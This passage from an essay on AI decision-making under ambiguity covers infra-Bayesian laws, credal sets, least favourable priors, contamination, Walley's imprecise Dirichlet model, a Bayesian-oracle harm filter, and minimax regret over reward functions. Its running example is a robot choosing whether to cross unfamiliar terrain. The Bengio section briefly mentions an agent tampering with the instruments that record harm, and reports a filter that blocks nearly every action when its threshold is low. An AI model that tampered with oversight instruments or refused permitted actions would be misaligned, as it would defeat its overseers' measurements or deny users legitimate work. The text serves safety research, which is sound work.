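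| What it would have said after tails | What it says now | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both environments made heads equally likely, so an agent that forgot about tails would see no difference between the two answers, each worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that remembers tails should give the same answer it would have given after tails. A sensible agent would have said "tails" then, since that helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS.

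Elga would presumably object, as he did to plans in general, that an agent should not value an option differently because of something that no longer affects its payoffs. Kosoy sees valuing options this way as an advantage. On AXRP she described a game in which Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the player for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 after heads. A player who would pay gains $499,950 on average, compared with nothing for one who would refuse. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs the player $100, so a player who ignores what would have happened after tails will refuse. A robot's designer has more reason to side with Kosoy than a player who has already been asked for the $100, because the designer chooses the robot's policy before the coin lands.

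Infra-Bayesian laws can also represent some predictors that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A law can leave Omega's prediction open and give the player infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then never a wrong prediction, so the player can expect $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Kosoy and Appel called this the Nirvana trick. In a less artificial version they found later, a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

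Kosoy says that the method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly expects the player to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The player then never sees it full, so nothing contradicts the prediction.

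### Does this replace a prior over rewards?

In all these examples the agent knew what each outcome was worth. The update requires a payoff function, because the constant b is the value of the branches the agent has ruled out. The robot at the edge of the lava has no payoff function, so it can't work out b.

One proposal is to treat the unknown human utility function as part of the environment. The state of the world would include a hidden entry r, the reward function that the designers have in mind. The agent's payoff rule would be fixed and known, and it would score each history using r. Laws could constrain r where there is evidence and leave it open elsewhere, and Murphy would choose the worst r that the law allows.

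For the robot with two routes, a single law that leaves the reward for the unfamiliar terrain open gives the same answer as planning against the worst reward in a set, since the short route is then worth −90. A prior over laws makes the robot less cautious. Suppose one law says that the terrain is forbidden with probability 0.01, another says nothing about it, and the second has weight w. The short route is then worth

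9(1 − w) − 90w = 9 − 99w

which is more than the long route's 6 if w is below 1/33, or about 0.03. With a weight of 0.02 the robot drives across, and with 0.05 it goes round. The builders no longer have to trust the figure of 0.01 completely, but they do have to say how much they distrust it, and nothing in the training data tells them.

Infra-Bayesianism is appealing partly because worst-case reasoning protects against an optimiser's tendency to choose options it has overrated. This protection matters most when the reward itself is uncertain. One objection is that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic, since people usually expect some good luck along with the bad. Laws can reflect this by limiting what Murphy may do, but only where the builders know enough to write the limits.

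Another reply is that a utility function that makes a worst-case planner behave well may look wrong to the people it is supposed to represent. Suppose the robot's set of values for p, the probability that the terrain is forbidden, runs from 0.01 to 0.05, and the designers would use 0.03 and drive across. With the true reward of −90 for crossing forbidden terrain, the robot goes around. To correct this by adjusting the reward, the designers would have to replace −90 with a figure above −70, which they don't believe. It would then be hard for them to tell from the robot's reward function whether it had learned their preferences correctly.

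The answer is that a successful learner's utility function should match people's own, apart from the choice of zero and unit, so it should make sense to them. That is reasonable if the agent learns the function from what people say they value. If people instead correct the agent's behaviour until it looks right, the learned utility function will also reflect the agent's decision rule.

### Rewards the agent cannot see

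The existing learning theorems don't apply if the reward is treated as part of the environment, because they assume that the agent knows its reward function and can work out its reward from what it observes. In Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for example, each hypothesis gives a credal set of outcomes for each action, so the agent is unsure what will happen but knows how much the designers would like each outcome.

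*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as one of the main gaps in the theory of agents. People care about things they don't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria, and an AI acting on their behalf would have to care about them too. The obvious workaround is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. An agent that maximises this substitute gets just as much true reward, on average over its prior, as one that maximises the true reward.

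But the substitute hides how much the agent still has to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that regret, measured here as the average shortfall from an agent that knows the truth, can differ between the two versions. In its example, two states have different rewards but look the same, so no experiment can tell them apart. The robot with p = 0.01 is in a similar position. The substitute reward is 9 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so by that measure the robot is right to drive across. Measured by the true reward, it loses 96 whenever the terrain is forbidden, or 0.96 per trip on average. If it never receives evidence about the terrain, that average will not fall, however many trips it makes.

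For ordinary rewards, theorists can often prove that an agent will learn if they assume that no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy points out that this assumption is not enough for hidden rewards. She suggests building on the theory of partial monitoring, which classifies simple games by how well players can learn from feedback that doesn't reveal their losses. In a later comment, she reported that Gergely Szűcs was working on the theory of hidden rewards.

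### Learning what a user wants

Kosoy's own plan for learning human goals doesn't start from a list of possible rewards. She calls it Computational Superimitation, and it was formerly Physicalist Superimitation. An imitator receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals more effectively. As the 2023 agenda describes it, the AI would go through its hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it would

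1. find all the agents that the universe contains;
2. pick out the user, for instance by looking for the agent with the tightest loop of cause and effect with the AI in its early history;
3. discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
4. infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior over hypotheses, using for each hypothesis the utility function of the user it contains.

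The fourth step faces the old difficulty that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy therefore looks for a utility function that the user's policy serves well and that has a short description. The contrived function takes about as long to describe as the policy, so its perfect fit gives it no advantage. Description length depends on the programming language, as it did for simplicity priors. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's policy would determine its utility function, at least locally and up to the choice of zero and unit. She has since noted that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true.

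The plan would use the user's own prior. Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, and in a fuller version of the plan the AI infers those beliefs along with the utility function. If this worked, the robot would use Alice's probability that unfamiliar terrain is harmless, and its builders would not have to supply one.

For now the plan is informal. An earlier version of the underlying theory could not represent a user who prefers that certain computations not run, and Kosoy says her group now has a seemingly satisfactory solution. But the group's current work is mostly on other topics. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists its main areas as learning that exploits structure in the world, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents. It mentions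 superimitation only as one candidate alignment method.

The plan could in principle supply the missing information about lava. It treats the user as a program that specifies what she would do even in situations that never arise, so the AI would not need to wait for Alice to encounter lava. But the AI has to infer that program from evidence. Two hypotheses about Alice may fit everything she has done equally well and still predict different behavior near lava, in which case the choice between them depends on the prior.

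## Who draws the set, and whether the arbitrary choice goes away

In place of a single prior, the methods in the last three sections require builders to choose the ends of a range, a list of reward functions, or weights on laws. A critic can say that this choice is just as arbitrary, and in the two-route example the critic is right. A maxmin robot in that example acts like a Bayesian robot whose single prior for p, the probability that the terrain is forbidden, is the highest value in the set. It takes the long route if that value is above 0.04 and the short route if it is below, whatever the lowest value is. Builders who couldn't justify a prior of 0.05 rather than 0.03 now have to justify a highest value of 0.05 rather than 0.03, with no more evidence than before.

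### The least favourable prior

Much the same is true of far more complicated problems. Let V(π, P) be the expected reward of policy π under prior P, and let C be the credal set. A least favourable prior P* is a member of C under which even the best policy earns as little as possible. Under fairly broad conditions,

max over π of min over P in C of V(π, P) = min over P in C of max over π of V(π, P)

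The left side is the most that any policy can guarantee, and the right side is the most that any policy can earn under P*. Let v be their common value, and let π* be a maxmin policy. Then π* earns at least v under every prior in C, including P*, and no policy earns more than v under P*. So V(π*, P*) = v, and π* is optimal for a Bayesian whose prior is P*.

*Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for this. The set of priors must be convex and compact, which for a finite list of possibilities means convex and closed. The agent must be able to randomise, and its expected reward must not jump in the wrong direction as the prior or the policy changes. The equation then follows from a theorem Sion proved in 1958. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that in general the equation can fail and a least favourable prior may not exist.

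Both failures are easy to produce. If the builders allow every p from 0.01 up to but not including 0.03, the short route's value can get arbitrarily close to 7, but no prior in the set makes it exactly 7. Without randomising, the agent that never sees which of its two actions is rewarded cannot guarantee any reward, although either action gives an expected reward of ½ per step under the least favourable prior.

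The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can be optimal under a least favourable prior without being a maxmin policy. When p ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, every value from 0.04 up is least favourable, because the best available route is worth 6 under all of them. At 0.04 the short route is also optimal, but it isn't a maxmin policy. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) proves that a policy that is optimal under some prior in the set is a maxmin policy if its value under that prior is also its lowest value anywhere in the set. Both routes are worth 6 at 0.04, but only the long route meets this condition, because the short route's value falls to 5 elsewhere in the set.

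*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that, for any decision problem, the least favourable prior is the member of the set with the greatest generalised entropy. The generalised entropy of a distribution is the smallest expected loss that someone who knew the distribution could achieve. For a forecaster who loses −log q after giving probability q to what happens, this is ordinary entropy. The maximum-entropy prior, which looked like an attempt at neutrality, is therefore also the worst case for this particular forecasting task.

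The least favourable prior depends on the task. Suppose a quantity is known only to be 0, 1 or 2. For the forecaster, the least favourable prior gives each value a probability of one third. For someone who has to name a single number and loses the square of the error, it gives 0 and 2 a probability of one half each. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) describes a similar result for estimating a number between −m and m. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on the two ends when m is small, and some on zero as well when m is somewhat larger, though hardly anyone would hold either prior as a belief.

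### What a set does that a prior cannot

Since the least favourable prior depends on the decision, a single prior may not reproduce all of an agent's choices. Suppose the robot can also put up a sign that keeps other robots off the terrain. Putting up the sign reduces reward by 3 and adds 100 if the terrain is forbidden, so its expected value is 100p − 3. If p can be anything from 0.01 to 0.05, the sign's lower expectation is −2 and a maxmin robot doesn't put it up.

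| Decision | What the maxmin robot does | Priors under which this is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Route alone | takes the long route | 0.04 or more |
| Sign alone | puts up no sign | 0.03 or less |
| Both, planned together | takes the short route and puts up the sign | 0.03 to 0.04 |

No Bayesian would make the first two choices together. People showed the same kind of pattern with Ellsberg's urns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Katie Steele's point that a set of priors justifies that pattern only if people's beliefs are indeterminate in Levi's sense, not just hard to introspect.

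A critic can reply that the robot should plan both jobs at once. The short route and the sign are together worth (10 − 100p) + (100p − 3) = 7 whatever p is, and a Bayesian with a prior of 0.035 would choose them too. Under the conditions above, a robot that picks one policy for its whole working life will always behave like some Bayesian. But 0.035 depends on the rewards for both jobs, and a third job could change it, so the builders couldn't have got it from their beliefs about the terrain. The set works more like a rule for producing a prior to suit each problem. The builders also have to decide which jobs the robot plans together, and here that decision changes the route.

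The builders also have a different responsibility. They need to include the correct distribution in the set, but they don't have to give its members the right weights. If the correct distribution is in the set, a maxmin policy will earn at least its lower expectation on average. Builders torn between 0.03 and 0.05 can include both, though they lose 3 units of expected reward if p is really 0.01. A Bayesian robot with a prior of 0.03 expects 7 from the short route, but it gets −10 on average if p is really 0.20. A maxmin robot whose set stops at 0.03 makes the same mistake.

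The meaning of "correct" is not obvious here. The designers either would forbid this terrain or wouldn't, so in one sense p is 0 or 1, and the range from 0.01 to 0.05 contains neither. The guarantee makes sense if p is a frequency, such as the share of unmentioned kinds of terrain that the designers would forbid, and the reward is an average over many trips. For a single kind of terrain, builders who want to be sure of including the truth have to include the reward function that forbids it, and the robot then goes round the terrain.

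Carr considers how a defender of sets might justify a range that stops at 0.8 and not at 0.80001. The defender could allow both ranges. But a defender of single priors could equally allow several priors, so the complaint that choosing one is arbitrary would no longer count against single priors. The defender could instead require the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. They nearly always are, so nobody could be more confident of one ordinary hypothesis than another, and the robot would never take the short route. The remaining answer is that the edges of the range are vague.

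Walley more or less conceded the point about edges. Carr quotes him as saying that a set meant to capture all of someone's beliefs needs "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory". He usually treated a set as an incomplete record of a person's beliefs. That doesn't help the robot's builders, because the robot has no beliefs beyond those in the set.

Some philosophers would let the builders narrow the set arbitrarily. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, argue that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise state of belief to a precise one, but not the other way. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks most people already accept some imprecision, since nobody gives the chance of rain to eight decimal places. He concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise to be in a particular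 case. Statisticians have several methods for deciding that.

### Contaminating a base prior

One recipe keeps the base prior P₀ and allows for the possibility that a fraction ε of it is wrong. The set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) describes the same construction for models of data and cites a proof that the result is a credal set. If the base prior gives the terrain a probability p₀ of being forbidden, the upper endpoint is p₀ + ε(1 − p₀). With p₀ = 0.01, this is above 0.04 when ε is above 1/33, or about 0.03. The infra-Bayesian robot in the last section had the same threshold, because giving weight ε to a law that leaves the terrain open amounts to contaminating the other law by ε.

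The base prior matters less as ε grows. With ε = 0.05, the upper endpoint is at least 0.05 for every base prior, so both engineering teams' robots, with priors of 0.01 and 0.10, go round. But the first robot would drive across with ε = 0.02, and the builders have no data that favour 0.05 over 0.02. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) takes ε as a small number given in advance. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) mentions a method that mixes an informative prior with a vague one and learns the proportions from the data. This helps when the data can conflict with the informative prior, but tests on grass and dirt can't conflict with a prior about lava.

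The builders also have to decide what Q may be. Take the Beta(1, 19) prior from the section on single priors, which gives p a mean of 0.05, and let ε be 0.02. The upper endpoint is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.069. The designers then rule on 30 other kinds of terrain and permit them all. If Q can be anything, it can put all its weight on the hypothesis that the designers permit those 30 and forbid this one. That hypothesis predicted the rulings perfectly, while the base prior gave them a probability of only 19/49, so the hypothesis's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.05. Meanwhile the base prior's own estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The new upper endpoint is

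0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069

and the 30 favourable rulings have changed nothing. Suppose instead that Q may contain only hypotheses under which every kind of terrain has the same independent chance of being forbidden. The upper endpoint then falls to about 0.02 and the robot drives across.

### Counting relevant cases

Walley proposed a set that doesn't need a base prior. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, the builders use Beta priors but fix only s, the number of imaginary past rulings behind them, and leave the share of bans among those rulings completely open. After n real rulings with k bans, p ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) gives the general definition for any number of categories.

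With no rulings at all, p can be anything from 0 to 1, so the robot takes the long route. After 30 rulings without a ban, the upper endpoint is 1/31, or about 0.032, if s = 1, and 2/32, or about 0.063, if s = 2. A robot with s = 1 then drives across, while one with s = 2 still takes the long route. The robot with s = 1 needs 25 rulings without a ban before it will cross, and the robot with s = 2 needs 49. If the reward for crossing forbidden terrain were −990, they would need 250 and 499.

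This improves on choosing a range directly, because enough relevant evidence will outweigh any value of s, but someone still has to choose s. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) explains that statisticians call a related model "near-ignorant", rather than ignorant, because its user has to supply a parameter. The usual choice for Walley's model is s = 2, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes as "not without controversy". That paper studies failures that hit several parts of a system at once, and finds that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when a kind of failure has never occurred. A similar worry applies to the robot, because its designers haven't banned anything yet. With s = 10, the robot would need 241 rulings without a ban.

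Before any data, the model allows any probability that the next ruling will be a ban. But *Limits of Learning* points out that it restricts the probabilities of combinations of rulings. With s = 1, the probability that the next two rulings will differ is at most 1/4, and with s = 2 it is at most 1/3. Someone who knew nothing about the designers would have no reason to accept either limit.

A larger difficulty is deciding which rulings are relevant. Suppose the 30 rulings were about surfaces such as mud, sand and gravel. If all of them count as evidence about lava, n is 30 and a robot with s = 1 drives into it. If only rulings about dangerously hot surfaces count, n is 0, the upper endpoint is 1, and the robot stays out for any value of s.

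### Keeping every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the posterior to choose the set. They imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the evidence, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly foresees harm. Listening to the most worried member avoids this, but some members' theories are too implausible to justify giving them a veto.

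Their rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. A safety filter then blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of harm.

The guarantee holds because, under Bayesian updating, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability doesn't rise over time on average. The chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is therefore at most δ. If the posterior stays above that level and α is below it, the true theory always stays in the set, because the combined probability in the rule can't exceed one. The highest probability of harm in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

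For this, the builders need only a lower bound on the prior probability of the truth, not the right prior, but they need to know how low to set it. Suppose they want δ = 0.05 and the robot's prior for "forbidden" is 0.01. If "forbidden" is true, α has to be below 0.0005. If the prior is 0.001 instead, α has to be below 0.00005. A theory that takes 100 bits to write might have a simplicity prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an α small enough to keep it in the set would also let in a vast number of other theories.

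Evidence can't shrink the set when it can't distinguish the theories in it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, the two theories predict the same data, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. A small enough α will probably keep both, so an agent could avoid tampering with the instruments if the first theory counts tampering as harm. Likewise, the robot that gives "forbidden" a prior of 0.01 keeps it in its set if α is 0.01 or less.

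Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The rewards depended on ten hidden bits, and a reward above a threshold made the machine explode. All 1,024 settings of the bits were equally probable at first, so a 95% guarantee required an α of less than about 0.00005. Over 10,000 runs for each setting, the filter blocked almost every action when α was close to 0 and often let the agent die when α was close to 1. In between, it performed much like a filter that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had an even chance of causing an explosion. They leave open how to limit overcaution, since simple theories that fit all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful.

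Each of these recipes has a setting that can decide the robot's route:

| Recipe | Starting point | The robot drives across if |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | base prior of 0.01 | ε is below 0.030 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | 30 permissions and no bans | s is below 1.25 |
| Posterior threshold | posterior of 0.01 for "forbidden" | α is above 0.01 |

α is the easiest of the three to reason about, because it is tied to an error rate that the builders can choose.

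Machine-learning systems often use sets that nobody draws by hand. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) mentions sets built from several trained predictors, among other methods. Where training data are plentiful, the predictors should mostly agree. On unfamiliar inputs, the width of the set depends on how many predictors there are and how their training happened to differ. The set therefore has a boundary even though the system's builders never considered where it should be.

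### Ordinary probabilities for laws

Infra-Bayesian agents usually assign ordinary probabilities to their laws and assume the worst within each one. In the discussion of a 2025 post by Gelb on credal sets, a reader asked what justifies this combination. An agent uses laws because the truth is outside its hypothesis space and it can't assign probabilities to what lies outside, so why should it be able to assign probabilities to the laws?

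Kosoy answered that her class of hypotheses does not contain the truth but probably contains an informative law that coarsens it. A coarsening leaves out some detail without ruling out what really happens. For example, "every second bit is 0" coarsens a complete description of any sequence with that property. She suggested starting with a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses, which would be too hard to compute with, and replacing each hypothesis with a manageable law that coarsens it. The laws are given the probabilities of the hypotheses they replace.

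She also gave a more practical reason. An agent's regret under a law is how much worse it does than an agent that knows the law. Complicated laws take longer to learn, so a single limit on regret for all the laws usually exists only if their complexity is limited. Weights allow a higher limit for complicated laws. If the average regret, with law Λᵢ given weight wᵢ, is at most R, then the regret under Λᵢ is at most R/wᵢ, because regret is never negative. For a law with a weight of 0.01, that limit is 100R. Used this way, the weights need not represent anybody's beliefs. They can also be left out. Kosoy said that her own papers use limits that hold for every law in a class, and that an agent could have a set of priors over laws instead of a single prior.

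Another reader, Pathak, had expected credal sets to be used differently. He proposed keeping complete environments as the hypotheses, having a credal set of priors over them, and using the highest expected regret under any prior in the set. A set with one prior gives Bayesian regret, and the vacuous set gives worst-case regret. He accepted the objection that this doesn't help when none of the environments is the true one. Adding every possible environment wouldn't help either. If every second bit is 0 and a learner can't predict the rest, an agent that knows the environment can still predict every bit. The learner can never do as well as that agent, but it can eventually do as well as one that knows only that every second bit is 0.

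Kosoy's proposal provides a source for the weights, but the builders still need a rule for coarsening, which means replacing a hypothesis the robot can't compute with by a law that leaves some things open. Suppose a simplicity prior gives "harmless" a probability of 32/33 and "forbidden" 1/33, as it did when the ban took five extra bits to write. If the robot can compute with both hypotheses, the short route is worth about 7 and it drives across. If it has to replace "forbidden" with a law that leaves the terrain open, nothing changes, because the worst case under that law is that the terrain is forbidden. But if it has to replace "harmless" with such a law, the short route is worth −90 and the robot goes round. Limited computing power at least gives the builders a reason to leave something open, which they lacked when they chose a range by hand. Still, there may be many laws the robot can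 compute with that coarsen the same hypothesis, and they can lead to different routes.

### Vague edges

The remaining answer to Carr is that sets have no sharp edges. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) argues that people's degrees of belief are often, if not always, somewhat vague. He combines the precise and imprecise models of probability and interprets the result as a model of vague belief. A simple way to make an edge vague is to give each prior a weight between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the evidence. For example, the robot's builders could give full weight to every p from 0.01 to 0.03 and let the weight fall steadily to zero at 0.07.

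The robot still needs a way to turn these weights into a choice.

| How the robot uses the weights | Value of p it acts on | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over priors with a weight of 0.8 or more | 0.038 | short |
| Maxmin over priors with a weight of 0.7 or more | 0.042 | long |
| Average of the priors, by weight | 0.032 | short |
| Average of the maxmin values at every cutoff | 0.050 | long |

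A cutoff brings back a sharp boundary between the priors in the set and those outside it. The builders could make the cutoff vague too, but then they would need weights for the possible cutoffs and a rule for using those weights. Averaging the priors avoids a cutoff but brings back a single prior. Carr expects defenders of vague sets to end up with a single prior, because she thinks the weights on the priors are just the agent's probabilities for which priors the evidence supports.

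For some decisions, the builders can stop well before this regress ends. If they had given full weight to every p from 0.01 to 0.05, with the weight falling to zero at 0.10, all four methods in the table would have sent the robot the long way round.

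## Reward functions have no common zero or unit

The two-route example assumed that scores under different reward functions can be compared on one scale. The short route scores 10 under the reward function that permits the terrain and −90 under the one that forbids it. If the builders add 100 to every total under the function that forbids the terrain, the short route scores 10 under that function and the long route 106. The long route still scores 96 more, so an agent that was sure of this function would behave as before. But the short route's lowest score is now 10 and the long route's is 6, so a robot that plans against the worst reward takes the short route.

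Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. Neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step, as long as the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit rank cities by temperature in the same order, but it makes no sense to take the lower of a Celsius reading and a Fahrenheit reading.

Evidence about what the designers want doesn't fix the zero or unit of a reward function. In inverse reward design, adding a constant to Alice's true reward multiplies exp(βV) by the same factor for every reward function she might have written, so the constant cancels. Doubling her true reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a designer who cares twice as much is indistinguishable from one who is more competent.

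Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin avoid the problem because their agent has a single utility function and is unsure only about probabilities. Their monotonicity axiom assumes that the ranking of lotteries is the same in every state of the world. If the state includes which reward function is right, that ranking can change from state to state. Builders could restore the axiom by describing outcomes as amounts of reward, but would then need a common scale for the reward functions. An infra-Bayesian agent whose laws leave the reward open also needs a common scale, because Murphy has to compare scores under different reward functions to find the lowest.

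### One choice under four rules

An agent has to choose between two options and doesn't know which of two reward functions is right.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 4 |

Maxmin picks B, whose lowest score is 4, over A, whose lowest score is 1. If the builders add 20 to reward 2, its scores become 21 for A and 24 for B. The lowest scores are then 10 for A and 6 for B, so maxmin picks A.

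Minimax regret picks A whether or not reward 2 includes the extra 20, because A falls 3 short of the best option under reward 2, while B falls 4 short under reward 1. But if the builders double the original reward 2, A scores 2 and B scores 8, so A's shortfall grows to 6 and minimax regret picks B. Maxmin also depends on the unit, and would switch to A if the builders multiplied the original reward 2 by more than 6.

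A Bayesian who gives reward 2 a probability of q also has to worry about units. If the builders multiply reward 2 by k, the expected advantage of A over B is

4(1 − q) − 3kq

Adding a constant to a reward function shifts the value of both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Multiplying reward 2 by k can change the choice, because doubling k has the same effect as doubling the odds of reward 2. With q at one half, the Bayesian picks A when k is 1 and B when k is 2. So a prior over reward functions doesn't determine a choice until somebody has fixed the units of those functions. The threshold of 0.04 in the two-route example depends on these units, because it comes from comparing a gap of 4 under one reward function with a gap of 96 under the other.

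| | Original | Reward 2 plus 20 | Reward 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | B | A | B |
| Minimax regret | A | A | B |
| Average with equal probabilities | A | A | B |
| Maximality with the vacuous set | either | either | either |

Maximality with the vacuous set needs no common scale, because it rules out an option only if another is better under every reward function. It can't settle this choice, because neither option is better under all of them. With a narrower credal set, maximality depends on the reward functions' units, as the Bayesian's choice does.

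Putting all the reward functions on a standard scale, say with 0 for the worst available option and 1 for the best, would make them comparable but lose information about how much is at stake. For the robot, the short route would then get 1 and the long one 0 under "harmless", and the reverse under "forbidden". The robot would drive across whenever p was below 0.5 instead of 0.04, because the scale would no longer reflect that breaking the designers' rule is much worse than a detour, which was the reason for writing −90. Setting the scale by everything the robot could do, not just the two routes, would keep some of that information, but the stakes would then depend on the worst thing it could do. Other methods set only a common zero, like the baseline in inverse reward design, or fix each function's mean and variance under a reference policy.

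### Minimax regret

Minimax regret deserves to be treated as a position of its own, since it is the only one of the worst-case rules that ignores added constants. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit it to Savage, who suggested the rule without endorsing it. They apply it to an agent that knows only a set R of possible reward functions. If V(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under r, then

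regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

Minimising the largest regret over R is the same as shifting each reward function so that its best policy scores zero and then applying maxmin. If the largest regret of the chosen policy is δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any reward function in R.

Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to maxmin because it counts a low score against a policy only if another policy would have scored higher under the same reward function. Suppose a third reward function scores A at −50 and B at −49. Maxmin picks B because of that one unit, whichever policy scores higher under the other functions. Under minimax regret, A's shortfall is only 1, which is too small to affect the choice.

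The price is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent doesn't take. Here is the original example with an option C added:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest regret without C | 3 | 4 | |
| Largest regret with C | 5 | 4 | 10 |

C has by far the largest regret, so the agent won't choose it. But C raises the best available score under reward 2 from 4 to 6, which adds 2 to A's regret, and the agent switches from A to B. If the agent can choose by tossing a weighted coin, the change is more gradual, but adding C still lowers the probability of choosing A from 4/7 to 2/7.

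Saying that C shows how much is at stake if reward 2 is right is a weak defence of this when the agent would never use C. A robot's menu is every policy it can carry out, so its route could change because of a new tool it doesn't use, or a safety rule that forbids something it was never going to do. Anyone able to add or remove options could also steer the robot without giving it any evidence about what its designers want.

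Minimax regret is also harder to compute than maxmin. For a fixed policy, an adversary can find the lowest score by minimising a linear function of the reward. To find the largest regret, it must choose a reward function and a rival policy together, which means maximising a convex function that can have many local maxima. The adversary must also keep the same reward function throughout the task, because it would be too powerful if it could choose again at each step, as some methods for maxmin allow. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) notes that direct computation is often infeasible even for one-off decisions, because there are so many possible decisions and utility functions.

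Regan and Boutilier build up the adversary's options gradually. They find the best policy against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy. They then search for the pair for which their policy falls furthest short of the rival, add it to the list and repeat. They stop when the search finds nothing worse than the pairs already listed. Finding the policy takes a linear programme, but the search needs a 0-or-1 variable for every action in every state, so the exact method worked only on small problems. An approximation that allows fractional values was much faster, and its average error was well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) speeds up another approach, which first lists every policy that is optimal for some reward function. The search then takes one linear programme per listed policy, but the list can be very long.

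The extra computation can save the user effort. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, a program narrowed the set by asking the user whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state was at least some number. It asked about rewards that were still very uncertain and that came up often under either its current policy or the adversary's rival policy. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. On a problem of sharing computing resources between servers, it asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards, while a version that planned with maxmin asked about 68%. After the first few questions on the random problems, the regret-based policies even had better worst cases than the maxmin ones, because the regret-based version had asked more useful questions.

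In all these tests the true reward lay in the set, and every range was already in the same units. For a real user, Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each question into a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over two others. If the lottery is always between the best and worst possible outcomes, those two supply the common zero and unit. This works well for a single person who can say what the best and worst outcomes are, but a designer who never thought of lava might name the wrong worst outcome.

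### Averaging over the rewards that fit a demonstration

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another. Many reward functions can explain the expert's behaviour. If the expert is optimal under r, it is also optimal under r − 1,000 and under 1,000r. If rewards can be shifted and scaled without limit, every policy has a maxmin score of minus infinity. Shifting a reward function by a constant doesn't change a policy's regret, but multiplying it by 1,000 multiplies the regret by 1,000. Under minimax regret, a policy's largest regret is therefore infinite unless the policy is optimal under every reward function that explains the expert's behaviour.

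Lazzati and Metelli give a case in which no policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the demonstrations. In a simplified version, the expert lives in a single state and always takes action 1, although action 2 would also have left it there. In the learner's environment, action 2 leads permanently to a new state. The demonstrations don't limit the reward in the new state, so a learner that always takes action 1 could miss out on any amount. They also don't limit how good action 1 is, so a learner that ever takes action 2 could lose any amount. Every policy therefore has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule can't rank them.

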